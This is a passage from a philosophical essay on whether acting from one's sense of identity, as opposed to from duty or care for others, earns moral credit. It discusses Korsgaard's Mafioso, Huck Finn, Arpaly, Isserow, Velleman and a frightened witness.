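A member of the Mafia could also say that he couldn't live with himself if he let his boss down. G. A. Cohen put this difficulty to Korsgaard in his commentary on her lectures. His Mafioso values himself as strong and, in the mob's sense, honourable, and believes he must kill when his boss tells him to. He may identify with this duty as closely as any doctor identifies with hers. But it is not a real duty, because joining a gang and taking pride in it does not oblige anyone to commit murder.

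Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, is in the reverse position. He helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck accepts the view of the people around him that an enslaved man is somebody's property, so he thinks he ought to turn Jim in and feels guilty when he doesn't. He concludes that he must be wicked, which is to be expected given his upbringing. Huck does what he really ought to do, but he doesn't identify with any duty to do it.

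### The killer's sister

Suppose the Mafioso has a twin sister. Doctors adopted her at birth, a mob family adopted him, and each twin came to identify with the family's work. When the phone rings at two in the morning, the sister thinks, "Being a doctor who goes is who I am," and drives to her patient, while her brother thinks, "Being a man who goes is who I am," and looks for his gun.

If such a thought is all that moves them, their motives seem to differ only in the name of the role. If the adoption agency had swapped the babies, the sister would have gone out to shoot people from the same motive. She does the right thing tonight because of where the agency placed her. If credit requires more than luck, she seems to deserve little for going. This is the reliability argument against acting from identification.

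The argument fails on the first-order reading, where the sister thinks, "I am her doctor, so I must go." Her brother could think, "I am the boss's man, so I must go," which has the same form. But being someone's doctor is a good reason to go to her when she is ill, whereas being the boss's man is no reason to shoot anyone. If the agency had swapped the babies, the sister would have had a different and worse motive. She was lucky to acquire the motive she has, as most decent people were lucky in their upbringing, but it is not luck that this motive leads her to do the right thing.

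One could try to defend the higher-order thought in the same way, since "being a doctor is who I am" mentions doctors and her brother's thought doesn't. Whether this works depends on why she identifies with her role. Suppose two doctors two hundred years ago are proud of bleeding their patients and then learn that it kills them. The first stops, because he loved the work only for making people better, while the second protests, because he loved being a man who bleeds people. The first doctor could not have been attached to killing in the same way, because his identity depended on his concern for his patients. But then that concern is what makes his motive reliable.

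The brother also believes that he has a duty, and this belief would motivate him just as well. If we count his murders against identification, we should also count them against belief in a duty, even if he can't be acting from duty itself because he has no duty to kill. The wish to do one's duty does have the advantage of giving a person a reason to find out what his duty is, and to stop if he was wrong about it. A person who wants to remain who he is has a reason not to ask, much as Casaubon had a reason not to learn German. But this advantage doesn't help a man who is already sure he knows his duty.

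### Korsgaard's reply to Cohen

Cohen also doubts that a law of one's own making can bind one tightly. In *Willing the Law*, Velleman quotes him as saying that there is "not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of". Korsgaard answers that such a law binds a person until he changes it, and that he can't change it without a reason, because someone who changed his mind at random would never have made up his mind at all.

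Velleman objects that if a person's own principles turn considerations into reasons, he can easily find a reason to change his law by adopting another principle. But Velleman thinks Korsgaard can answer that the Mafioso's impulses and practical identities are already in place when he acts, and that he can't replace them on the spot.

This makes the mob's code harder to dismiss, so Korsgaard needs to say what is wrong with obeying it. In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) responds to several of her commentators' objections, including that her focus on identity makes moral motivation "unattractively egoistic". In the passage on the Mafioso that Velleman quotes, she says his obligation is in a sense real, "because it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She says it would be tidier to hold that he only seems to have an obligation, but she rejects this "easy way out".

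But she thinks reflection would lead him out of the mob. If he asked why being strong and honour-bound matters, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity has value. If her other arguments succeed, this commits him to valuing everyone's humanity, and so to giving up his role.

Velleman calls this version of Kant's theory "concessive". For Kant, a man who chooses to kill must also will a principle of killing, and the contradiction in willing that principle stands in the way of the murder. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and doesn't have to will it again in order to kill. He has reasons to commit the murder, and other reasons not to be the sort of person who has those reasons, but becoming a different sort of person would take longer than committing the murder. Velleman assumes that Korsgaard still thinks the killing is morally wrong, but doubts that she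 can show it to be irrational.

Other philosophers have tried to close this gap. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends Korsgaard against Cohen and Velleman, arguing that both overlook the way inadequate reflection explains immoral acts. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection requires relating to other people as equals. These replies seem promising for a Mafioso who has never asked why honour matters, but they are harder to apply to one who has thought about it for years and decided that it does, unless we take his conclusion as proof that he reflected badly.

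Korsgaard's concession matters less for the question of what is admirable. She says she isn't suggesting that we should encourage the Mafioso to resist his "wanton urges to tenderness or forgiveness". So even if his code binds him in some sense, he deserves no admiration for living up to it. Identification might help explain why a person has an obligation without making her admirable for fulfilling it.

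### Good reasons to have an identity

Scanlon doesn't have to concede that the Mafioso has any obligation to kill, because he holds that a role provides reasons only if there is good reason to be in it. He thinks citing a role as though it needed no further justification is a form of what Sartre called bad faith, an evasion of responsibility. He compares this to a greedy man citing his greed to justify taking the largest slice of pizza. The man may be right that he is greedy, but his greed doesn't justify taking the slice.

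Scanlon applies the same standard to himself. He is committed to promoting the rule of law, tolerance and equal rights in the United States. If someone asked him why, he thinks the answer "Because I am an American" would be somewhat evasive, or at least incomplete. Living there gives him a special concern with what happens there, and he is entitled to take part in its politics, but his main reason is that the ideals are worth promoting. He supposes that someone might call this commitment part of his identity, but that seems to add nothing to his reasons, which he thinks are already sufficient.

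The killer's sister meets Scanlon's condition, since medicine is well worth practising. But if she has never wondered whether medicine does anyone any good, and goes only because being a doctor is who she is, the value of her work is no part of her motive. To escape the reliability argument, she would have to be willing to give up the role if she found that it was worthless.

Even this might not be enough, since Scanlon also thinks it is too self-regarding to join a worthy project mainly for the meaning it gives one's life. Consider a man who fills sandbags against a flood for that reason, and who would never join a project that wasn't worthwhile. He can be relied on to do the work, and he wouldn't have stayed in the Mafia. But if his neighbours learned why he was there, they might still wish that he cared a little more about their houses. So unreliability and self-regard are separate faults,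 and correcting one may leave the other.

### How Huck could deserve credit

One night the Mafioso might give in to tenderness and let a man go, then despise himself for being weak. Like Huck, he would have done the right thing while believing it was wrong. Whether such people deserve credit depends on what gives an act moral worth.

*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two camps. One holds that a right act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Paulina Sliwa adds that the person must know it is right, whereas Zoë Johnson King requires only that they do the right thing deliberately. The other camp, which includes Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, holds that the person must act for the features that make the act right, such as the relief it brings to someone in pain. Tal and Tierney call these motives "higher-order" and "first-order" respectively.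 The labels are unrelated to the two readings of identification, since "because it is right" is a thought about the act, not the person's identity.

Both camps want to deny moral credit for acts that are right only by accident. Tal and Tierney imagine a professor who gives her students extensions during a pandemic to get good evaluations. She earns no moral credit, since the same motive might have led her to inflate their grades. Now suppose she does it because she cares about the students, but wrongly believes that she ought never to break the university policy that the extensions violate. Markovits would say that this is no accident, because the professor is moved by what makes the act right, but Sliwa and Johnson King would disagree. Concern for others can also lead people to act wrongly, as in Barbara Herman's example of someone who kindly helps an art thief carry a heavy painting.

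Johnson King accordingly says that Huck's care for Jim is a praiseworthy trait, but that he does the right thing accidentally and isn't praiseworthy for it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly suggests that Huck acts on his gradual discovery that Jim is a human being, much like himself and the other friends he might want to help. If so, she thinks, his act has moral worth. Her less dramatic example is Ted, who believes drinking is immoral but buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is in crisis and it would help her talk. He doesn't think of himself as much of a moral guy, and he is being a good friend.

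Arpaly holds that moral worth comes from a close connection between what a motive is about and what morality is about, not from the motive's statistical reliability. This suggests a better version of the reliability argument. The doctor who goes out at night because it is who she is has a motive that is not about anything that makes it right for her to go. That is true even if she turns up more regularly than a colleague who goes out of compassion, and even though the story about the swapped babies is far-fetched.

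Huck's case shows the same thing. Suppose he had reasoned that he was a wicked boy and that helping Jim was wicked, so he should help Jim. He would have acted from his identity and done the right thing, but only because he was wrong about what was wicked. Readers who admire Huck do so because he couldn't bring himself to betray Jim.

### What would make each person stop

Arpaly has a test for telling the two moral motives apart. Diana cares about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Deirdre cares about the things that in fact make acts right, such as people's welfare and freedom. Both behave well. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses, even though she now believes that refusing is wrong.

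We can add a third woman, Ida, who clears the snow from her elderly neighbour's path because being a good neighbour is who she is. Suppose a relative convinces her that she has never been a good neighbour. If her view of herself was her only motive, she may stop. Diana and Deirdre would keep clearing the path even if they were told the same about themselves, because it would still be icy and they would still think they ought to clear it. Doing something because it is right therefore differs in motive from doing it because of who one is, and an objection to one motive is not automatically an objection to the other.

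### Having it both ways

In *Moral Worth*, Isserow (2020) defends the pluralist view that Diana's motive and Deirdre's can each give an act moral worth. She invents Schmuck Finn, who had much the same upbringing as Huck but has read some moral philosophy and concluded that his society is wrong about slavery. He still feels disdain for people of other races and can't bring himself to value Jim's freedom for its own sake, but he helps Jim escape because he wants to do what is right.

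Schmuck is not a lovely person, but Isserow thinks he deserves praise for this act because he questions his own hateful inclinations and resists them. A warmer Schmuck would also deserve praise, but for something else, so she doesn't think compassion would simply add to his credit.

Her defence depends on distinguishing two kinds of conscience. A person with a Jiminy Cricket conscience, which she names after Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film, follows a list of rules. A person with a scrupulous conscience recognises that other people have claims on him and is willing to ask whether his rules are the right ones. Isserow gives moral credit only for acting on the scrupulous kind. The Mafioso has the Jiminy Cricket kind, and the rules he follows are his boss's.

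Isserow's subtitle is "Having it Both Ways", and Arpaly's is "You Can't Have it Both Ways". Arpaly starts from the idea that trying counts for something. If a motive can give right acts moral worth, then someone who acts purely from it but does wrong through an honest mistake is not to blame. People who want to do right sometimes honestly believe that a wrong act is right. So if wanting to do right can give an act moral worth, an honest belief that one is doing right must excuse a wrong act.

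Arpaly then argues that a false moral belief must also be able to cancel esteem, since false beliefs about ordinary facts can cancel both blame and esteem. If Eve gives Sasha poison, honestly believing that it is vitamins, she is not to blame. If she gives him vitamins, believing that they are poison, she deserves no esteem, even if she does it only because she enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Similarly, if believing that a wrong act is right cancels blame, believing that a right act is wrong cancels esteem. Huck believes that his act is wrong, so he would deserve no esteem. But if acting for the features that make an act right is enough for moral worth, he does deserve esteem. The two motives therefore can't both be enough.

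The comparison between Eve and Huck is open to doubt. Eve mistakenly thinks the pills are poison, so she can't be giving them to Sasha for the sake of his health. Huck's mistake doesn't stop him from helping Jim for Jim's sake, because he knows what would happen to Jim if he turned him in. Isserow could therefore say that esteem requires one good motive and that Huck has one.

The pluralist would still have to deal with what Arpaly calls the honest Nazi, who sincerely believes that his crimes are right. If wanting to do right is a good enough motive for moral worth, he seems to have an excuse. Isserow finds it hard to accept that a conscientious slaveholder could be blameless, and even harder that he could deserve praise. She replies, among other things, that on some accounts of evidence, actual slaveholders had excellent evidence that slavery was wrong. Arpaly agrees that many Nazis probably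 came to their beliefs through anger, pride or fear. But she thinks people can hold false moral beliefs honestly when nobody around them disagrees, as Kant probably did when he condemned masturbation. So the pluralist may have to excuse a few people she would rather blame.

Whoever wins this argument, Arpaly's starting point counts against identity as a source of credit, even without the case of the swapped babies. We might say of a sincerely mistaken person that at least he tried to do the right thing, but it would be strange to say of the Mafioso that at least he was being himself. If he is to blame for a murder he commits purely because it is who he is, then by Arpaly's standard that motive can't give full moral worth to anyone's right acts.

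Arpaly allows that some motives could earn partial credit even though they sometimes lead to blameworthy acts. If she cheers up a sad student with a true compliment but would have been just as willing to make one up, her benevolence is still worth something, because protecting people's welfare is part of what morality is about. Being true to one's identity doesn't seem to be part of morality in the same way.

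### Three gossips and a fourth

Tal and Tierney think philosophers have concentrated too much on right acts. They describe three people who each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing it is wrong. Cecile and Sebastian would both rather not do wrong, but Cecile wants to be popular and Sebastian wants to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants to be popular and also wants to do something wrong.

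Tal and Tierney judge that Sebastian and Isabelle are more blameworthy than Cecile. Sebastian wants the harm that makes the act wrong, and Isabelle is attracted by its wrongness, while Cecile has neither motive. Both kinds of motive therefore affect blame. Tal and Tierney infer that both can also affect the moral worth of right acts, a view they call Dual Pertinence.

One could object that Sebastian and Isabelle just have worse characters. Tal and Tierney reply that their judgments of the three would not change even if all three had had equally good characters until that moment. One could also object that praise and blame work differently. Susan Wolf suggests that people have clearer intuitions about blame, because undeserved blame does someone an injustice and undeserved praise is usually harmless. Tal and Tierney take this as a reason to begin with blame.

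The inference to praise seems acceptable because Dual Pertinence is only the thesis that each kind of motive can affect moral worth, not that it always does or by how much. Isabelle's wish to do wrong makes her act worse, but it would take more argument to conclude from this that a wish to do right always makes an act better.

Suppose a fourth gossip at the party, Victor, reveals a friend's secret because he has always been the man with the news, and keeping quiet wouldn't be like him. He seems about as blameworthy as Cecile, and less so than Sebastian or Isabelle. Likewise, a Mafioso who kills because it is who he is seems about as bad as one who kills for money, and not quite as bad as one who enjoys his victims' fear. This suggests that the thought of one's identity is morally neutral in itself, like the wish to be popular. If so, it would add nothing to the credit for a right act, but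 it could reduce that credit by taking the place of a better motive.

The content of the identity may matter. If Victor prided himself on humiliating people, his motive would be nearly as bad as Sebastian's. For the same reason, the thought "I am someone who looks after her patients" may be a little better than neutral, though presumably it is better because it concerns the patients.

### The doctor again

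These views mostly agree about the doctor whose patient has a fever. On the first-order reading, she thinks, "I am her doctor, and I must go." Arpaly and Markovits can give her credit, because the patient's illness and her relation to the patient are among the things that make it right to go. Sliwa and Johnson King can also give her credit if "I must go" includes the thought that going is right. Isserow can give her credit whether or not it includes that thought.

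"Because it is my duty" is more ambiguous. The doctor may mean that she owes the patient this visit. That debt helps to make the visit right, so she would be acting for the kind of reason Arpaly favours. Or she may mean that morality requires her to go, whatever the explanation. That is the motive Sliwa requires and Arpaly rejects. People who act from the duty itself could have either motive, so Arpaly's objection applies only to some of them.

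On the higher-order reading, the doctor goes because being a doctor is who she is. If this is her only motive, she acts neither because going is right nor for anything that makes it right, so she gets no credit from either camp or from Isserow. Johnson King's view might credit a woman who wants to be someone who does the right thing and therefore sets out to do it, since she seems to do it deliberately. But Isserow understands acting from duty as caring about morality for its own sake, which would exclude her if she cared about it only for the sake of being that kind of person. Dual Pertinence doesn't rule out crediting her in that case, but it gives no reason to.

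However, most people in the doctor's position have several motives. If she also goes because the patient is ill and she is the patient's doctor, she can get credit for that on most of these views, whatever else she is thinking.

### When "it is right" is the surplus thought

The thought that an act is right can also seem one thought too many. Michael Smith, whom Tal and Tierney quote, says that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the happiness of their children and friends. In his view, someone who cares only about doing what she believes to be right has made a fetish of morality. Arpaly no longer needs this charge for her argument, but it explains some of the suspicion about Diana.

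Isserow accepts that the thought is sometimes unwelcome. Suppose you can get to an important job interview overseas only if a friend lends you the airfare. One friend sees how much the interview matters and lends you the money at once. Another sees this too, but first weighs the moral merits of the loan. Isserow thinks the second friend discounts the friendship, even if she then lends you the money.

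Suppose a third friend lends you the money because she is the kind of person who comes through for people. She may have been quicker to lend it than anyone, so your complaint, like the drowning wife's, would be that she was thinking about herself, whereas the second friend was at least thinking about the loan.

In other cases, the thought of what is right is welcome. In an example that Isserow adapts from Hallvard Lillehammer, Meryl's marriage is going badly and she is tempted to have an affair. She knows that this would devastate her husband, but for the moment she is too apathetic to be moved by that. She stays faithful because she wants to do what is right, and she needs this motive because no other is keeping her faithful.

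Thinking about what is right can also help someone decide between things she cares about. Another of Isserow's examples is a conference organiser who is inclined to invite a friend to speak, though a stranger's work fits the topic better. She stops to ask whether that would be fair, and she may need to, because her loyalty to her friend conflicts with her concern for fairness. If she thinks instead that being a loyal friend is who she is, she will probably invite the friend, and the stranger will have good reason to complain.

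## Resisting temptation by thinking of the person one wants to be

Meryl stayed faithful by thinking about what was right, because for the moment her husband's feelings did not move her. Other people get through such moments by thinking about the person they want to be. A man who used to gamble may need to tell himself, as he passes a betting shop, that he doesn't do that any more, while a woman who has never wanted to gamble can walk past without needing that thought.

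Velleman (2020) discusses a thought of this kind in "Motivation by Ideal", an essay first published in 2002 and collected in *Self to Self*. He describes how a colleague who studied rational choice gave up smoking. The colleague could explain exactly why he was stuck. Smoking wasn't worth it in the long run, but the next cigarette always seemed worth smoking, since he could just as well quit after it. To stop, he had to refuse some particular cigarette that it made sense to smoke. He told Velleman that he did this by not thinking of himself as a smoker.

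The suggestion that he had been pretending was Velleman's, not the colleague's own. The colleague was still addicted, and so still a smoker, but on Velleman's interpretation he played the part of a non-smoker as an actor would. His success doesn't show that he did it this way, since he might have made a resolution or kept his mind off cigarettes. (Psychologists have tested whether wording that refers to identity changes what people do.) But the suggestion is worth pursuing because it explains how a person could benefit from a false picture of himself.

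### How an ideal moves someone who does not yet fit it

Velleman's explanation begins with tae kwon do, which he and his wife practised together. For years he regularly kicked her in the head, though she wore a foam helmet and he wore padded footgear. He trained to get fit and have fun, but that doesn't explain why he kicked as if he were in a fight. He thinks he did so because he had a store of aggression with no particular target and was imagining that someone was attacking him. Some students imagine the attack but have little aggression, and their threatening yells come out as peeps. Others have plenty of aggression but can't imagine wanting to hurt a woman, so they only go through the motions when they face one.

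An imaginary attack could move him even though he knew that nobody was attacking him. Velleman's explanation is that people want their own actions to make sense to them, so they tend to do whatever fits the story they have in mind. The story is usually true, but an imaginary one can guide them in the same way. The smoker's true story was about an addict going without cigarettes, who would next have to cope with withdrawal and would then probably relapse. In the imaginary story he had no habit, so he had no reason to light a cigarette. He still had the shakes, but he could treat them as an unexplained irritation.

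Velleman describes an ideal as an image, either of another person or of oneself as one is not yet, that one can get "carried away with enacting". He prefers this to the simpler view that an ideal moves people by making them want to resemble it. Suppose a man admires his generous aunt and gives money away to be like her. He isn't acting from generosity, so he has failed to imitate what he admires. Velleman thinks he would do better to imagine that he is generous and let whatever tenderness he has play the part of generosity, and in time he may become generous.

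This method requires a person to ignore facts. The smoker's craving was a real reason to smoke, and he left it out of his reasoning. Velleman concludes that the smoker acted irrationally in one respect, but that he had good reason to start pretending and became more rational by doing so, because his reasons then conflicted less.

### The frightened witness

The smoker mainly benefited himself, but a witness to a crime may have to act for someone else. A woman saw a man beat up a shopkeeper, and the police have charged the wrong person. Only she can clear him, and she knows she ought to testify. On the morning of the trial, the attacker's brothers are sitting outside the courtroom, and she is frightened. She thinks, "I am not someone who stays silent," and goes in.

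If she had gone home instead, she would have shown moral weakness, which is failing, or being liable to fail, to do what one judges one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition of the broader failing, on which a person is weak-willed if she intentionally does one thing while believing she could do another that she judges better, all things considered. Some philosophers have denied that this ever happens. R. M. Hare held that anyone who genuinely judges that she ought to do something does it if she can. On his view, if the witness goes home, either her fear has made her unable to testify or she doesn't really think she ought to. But people often seem to fail when neither is true. J. L. Austin describes taking two portions of an ice-cream bombe that has one portion for each diner. He may be going against his principles,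 but he doesn't lose control of himself, and he says we often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Richard Holton argues instead that a weak-willed person gives up a resolution, an intention she formed to withstand the inclination she now gives in to. Stroud and Svirsky (2019) mention in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Holton later became less sure that this is what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. But the idea of a resolution fits the witness well. If she told herself the night before that she would testify however frightened she was, then "I am not someone who stays silent" may be her way of reminding herself of that resolution.

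It also matters that the witness is weak and not helpless. The usual test is whether she could have resisted her fear. Gorman's *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* proposes another. A person acts compulsively if she acts on a desire only to get rid of it, whereas a weak-willed person would, on reflection, give some weight to what she desires. The witness reasonably gives weight to her own safety, so going home would be weakness. Running out of the building only because the urge had become unbearable would be closer to compulsion, and few people would blame her for it.

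### What the thought does for her

The witness's thought of the person she wants to be might have replaced her duty as her motive. Suppose she has stopped thinking about the defendant and testifies because she couldn't bear to be a person who keeps quiet. She then has the same fault as Brown, who visited his friend in order to be a good friend. If a lawyer asks whether the attacker had a knife, and she couldn't see his hands, she might say more than she knows in order not to stay silent, whereas she would say that she couldn't see if she cared about the defendant or about her duty to him.

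The thought might instead have added its force to the duty. She wants to do right by the defendant and she also wants not to be someone who keeps quiet, and neither wish alone would have been enough to make her speak up despite the danger from the attacker's brothers. She deserves some credit, because her duty did move her. It is harder to say how much, but it can't depend only on whether the duty would have been enough on its own. Most people's sense of duty would be too weak for some danger, and hers was not feeble if it would have been enough against any milder one.

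Finally, she might have used the thought to get herself to act. She knows that she freezes when she is afraid. Sitting in the corridor, she notices that she isn't getting up, and she deliberately thinks, "I am not someone who stays silent," because the defendant needs her to get into that room.

Her duty may still seem to be her ultimate motive. If she had taken a deep breath or brought her sister to hold her hand, nobody would say that she testified for the sake of the breath. Thinking of the person she wants to be seems to be just one more thing she does in order to do her duty.

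But unlike a breath, the thought may itself be a motive. Suppose a man knows he ought to visit his mother in her care home, but also knows he will find an excuse not to. He bets a friend a thousand pounds that he will go. He makes the bet from duty, but if he thinks only about the money when the day comes, he goes for the money. The witness could likewise summon the thought from duty and then walk in from pride. So the fact that duty started the process isn't enough to show that she walked in from duty.

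Velleman thinks the smoker succeeded only because he got carried away, which seems to make this worse. But he also explains how other motives can restrain a person who is carried away. Tae kwon do students look as though they want to kill each other, yet they pull their kicks, and a student who draws a drop of blood immediately kneels with his back to his opponent. Respect for his opponent isn't part of the fight he imagines, but it limits what he does throughout and ends the fight when he goes too far. The witness's duty could restrain her in the same way. She may not think about it while she gives her name, but it keeps her to what she saw. If an usher told her that the prosecution had dropped the case, she would happily go home. The man with the bet, by contrast, would call at the care home even if his mother was away for the day, as long as his friend agreed that it counted.

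It also matters what the witness imagines. An admirable person who speaks up is usually thinking about the defendant and trying to remember the colour of a jacket, not about the fact that she is speaking up. To play this part properly, the witness has to think about those things too. Unlike the man with the generous aunt, she already has the motive the part requires. She cares about the defendant, so she only has to pretend to be less afraid.

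Her duty therefore remains her ultimate motive if it continues to guide her while the thought of the person she wants to be helps her act on it. The thought is then a supporting motive.

She can care enough about her duty to summon the thought but not enough to walk in without it, because thinking a sentence is much easier than walking past the brothers. People set alarm clocks for a similar reason, since setting one at eleven at night takes far less resolve than getting up at five without it.

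### Why courage may be a special case

Williams remarks in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* that being aware of one's own disposition may help a person to be brave, but he thinks that with some other virtues it tends to destroy the motive. He leaves the difference for further inquiry. One explanation is that courage has no motive of its own, so if the witness thinks about how brave she is, she isn't neglecting anything that courage requires her to think about. But generosity requires attention to what somebody needs, and a man thinking about his own generosity has less attention to give to that.

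A person often needs courage first and another virtue a moment later. Suppose a woman sitting with a dying friend finds it so painful that she wants to leave. Thinking "I am not someone who walks out" may keep her in the chair. But if she is still repeating it ten minutes later, she won't hear what her friend is saying.

Williams thought people may need self-esteem while acquiring good motives, and this is easiest to accept in a child. A girl owns up to breaking a neighbour's window, and her father tells her that she is an honest person. The next time she breaks something, she owns up again, partly because she liked hearing that. It would be harsh to call this moral self-indulgence, though we hope that at thirty she will think mostly about the neighbour. Williams adds that people can't acquire every good motive this way, because some people act from virtuous motives for which they have no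 concept, and nobody can admire herself for a quality she has no idea of.

### Kant on cultivating sympathy

Kant thought feelings could help people do their duty, though he is often pictured as wanting duty to be the only motive. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argues that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural sympathy. He says we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live to spare ourselves painful feelings. He thinks nature gave us these feelings partly to get us to do what the thought of duty alone might not.

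A man who follows this advice visits a sickroom because he ought to, becomes fond of one of the patients, and finds it easier to go the following week. His sympathy supports his duty much as the witness's self-image supports hers, but it is safer to rely on because it directs his attention to the patient, whereas her self-image directs her attention to herself. If sympathy became his only motive, he would still be visiting for the patient's sake, though he might need his sense of duty to stop him from helping an art thief carry a heavy painting. If self-image became the witness's only motive, she would be testifying for her own sake.

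It may also be less useful in an emergency, because people can't easily produce a feeling in thirty seconds and fear tends to crowd out sympathy, whereas a short sentence is always available. Still, if the defendant's wife is sitting on the opposite bench, the witness might do well to look at her first, because the witness doesn't need the sentence if that look is enough to get her through the door.

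Velleman thinks that emulating a good person generally falls short of being one, but that Kant's moral theory provides an exception. Someone who emulates a generous person is not yet generous. But Kant's ideal is a will that acts out of respect for that same ideal, so a person who emulates it out of respect is already doing what makes it ideal. If the witness pictures a woman who respects her duty, she may already be that woman if she goes into the courtroom out of respect for that image, but not if she just finds it flattering.

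### Whether struggle adds credit

Aristotle would have placed the witness below the best kind of person. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes the self-controlled person, who has strong desires to do what he shouldn't and overcomes them, from the virtuous person, who has no such desires. Yao explains that on this view the virtuous person acts wholeheartedly, so strength of will isn't a mark of true excellence, though it is clearly better than weakness. Yao has questioned whether virtue requires wholeheartedness.

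Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, defends the view, close to Aristotle's, that morally ideal action is spontaneous. One example is Margot, who took in strangers, worked with the resistance, and said she never thought about what to do before doing it. Arridge compares her to an expert driver, who hears the engine and moves the stick, while a learner has to think about every gear change. Learners are right to think, and would drive worse if they didn't, but their thinking makes up for a lack of skill. Arridge concludes that an action based on deliberation can't earn full moral credit, although it can have a kind of worth that spontaneous action lacks.

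This argument is about people who are unsure what to do, and the witness is quite sure. But she too is using a thought to make up for something, her tendency to freeze, and Arridge's point about learners seems to apply to her. It would be foolish for her to copy Margot and wait for the right action to come spontaneously, because she might go home without acting. Arridge also thinks that expertise includes knowing when to stop and think, and a witness who knows that she freezes and prepares for it has some of this self-knowledge.

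Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, likewise holds that someone who has fully taken on an ideal rarely thinks about it. If I have the ideal of being a good daughter, my mother's illness simply strikes me as a reason to see that she gets good care. Someone who is moved by the thought that a good daughter would never neglect her mother has usually not completely internalised the ideal. Buss compares people who have to infer their reasons from a general principle to someone who has to measure two lines because she can't see that one is longer. The witness, by contrast, clearly sees that the defendant's innocence is a reason to testify, but she is too frightened to get up.

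That difference matters because many of us would admire the witness more for being frightened. In "Virtues and Vices", Philippa Foot explains when difficulty should increase our admiration. Some difficulties come from a person's circumstances and others from a defect in his character. A poor man who returns a lost wallet shows more honesty than a rich man who does, because poverty makes returning it harder. But if the rich man finds it hard because he enjoys taking things, his struggle shows that he is not very honest.

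Most decent people would be afraid of the attacker's brothers, so the witness's fear isn't a defect, and by overcoming it she shows how much the defendant matters to her. If she had struggled because she disliked the defendant's accent or didn't want to miss lunch, the same effort would have revealed something bad about her. Even Aristotle allows that a brave man will be pained at the prospect of death, and all the more if he has a good life to lose.

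So struggle does not seem to earn credit by itself. It lets a person show how much she cares, and sometimes it shows that she cares too little. If a second witness, equally devoted to justice, testifies on a day when the brothers have stayed at home, she has done something less impressive. But she isn't a worse person, and she may not have needed to think about herself.

### When the witness stays silent after all

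A thought that helps a person resist temptation can also cause trouble when she gives in. In "Backsliding and Bad Faith" (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023), Justin White discusses Samantha, who has always apologised to keep the peace, even when she wasn't wrong. She declares that she is not going to be that person any more, but when tempers rise, she apologises again.

Within a person's practical identity, White distinguishes how she thinks of herself, which Korsgaard emphasised, from how situations strike her. Samantha has changed how she thinks of herself, but a raised voice still strikes her as calling for an apology. In White's terms, she has a "residual" practical identity that she no longer values. Losing it may take a long time and some luck.

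A lapse therefore doesn't prove that Samantha's aspiration was false, and her disappointment with herself is some evidence that it was real. But other people could use the same words without meaning to change. White imagines a man who agrees to stay late at work on the night of a family event. If he says "That's not who I am" and is trying to change, he is recommitting himself. If he says it to silence his family's complaints, he is in denial. He could also resign himself and say that working too much is just who he is. White thinks denial and resignation are both in bad faith, because the man avoids responsibility for the way he is when he denies it, and for his power to change when he resigns himself.

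Suppose the witness loses her nerve and goes home. If she tells herself that this wasn't really her, she may feel no need to do anything about it. If she concludes that she is a coward, she may also do nothing, because she no longer sees herself as someone who would testify. If she meant "I am not someone who stays silent" as a description, one failure refutes it. If she meant it as an aspiration, she can ring the court with a bad conscience and try again. Her duty remains whatever she has found out about herself, because the trial is still going on and the defendant is still innocent, so she ought to ring that afternoon.

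She may also be tempted to save her self-image by changing her mind about the duty, perhaps by deciding that the jury would never have believed her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre thinks it is usually more rational to fail while admitting that one ought to have acted than to rationalise the failure. Staying clearheaded can then be "a modest accomplishment". It is harder for somebody who can't admit the failure without giving up her idea of who she is.

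White's advice seems to conflict with Velleman's. The smoker quit by leaving his cravings out of the story, whereas White thinks people who want to change should acknowledge the tendencies they are trying to leave behind. Both could be right about different moments. It may help the smoker to act as though he has never wanted a cigarette when somebody offers him one, but he should remember that he is addicted when deciding whether to keep a packet in the kitchen for visitors.

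### The aspiration in an ideal

The witness's thought is less self-centred if it expresses an ideal and not just a picture of herself. Buss argues that every personal ideal contains an aspiration to be good in some way one doesn't yet fully understand, so it always makes sense to ask whether one has the ideal right. A mother whose idea of good mothering seems to let her daughter wear pyjamas to school can wonder whether a good mother would really allow it. Someone who has decided to hunt for mushrooms can't wonder in the same way whether what she is hunting might really be foxes.

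If the witness has the ideal of not staying silent, she thinks that speaking up is a good way to be, and she can discover that it sometimes isn't. A friend might confide that she is pregnant, and the friend's mother might then ask what is going on. The witness can see that she should say nothing, and that her ideal never required her to reveal everything she knows. If she only wanted to fit an image of an outspoken woman, she would have no reason to keep quiet. Her aspiration connects how she thinks about herself with what other people need from her.

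Thinking of the person one wants to be doesn't guarantee the right answer. Buss notes that a hit woman could have the ideal of being good at her work. People can also use more respectable ideals to hold on to a mistake. In Arpaly's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She discounts her growing sadness and restlessness, although her talents lie elsewhere and she has good reason to leave. If she gets herself to the laboratory each morning by thinking "I am not someone who gives up", the thought works as well for her as it did for the witness, but she would be better off if it failed.

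To discover this, Emily would have to ask whether she should be doing chemistry, not whether she is a quitter, and preferably at the weekend rather than at the laboratory door. Before she reached the corridor, the witness should also have settled whether she ought to testify, because any doubt she felt with the brothers watching her would probably have been fear.

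## Experiments that ask people to be voters and helpers

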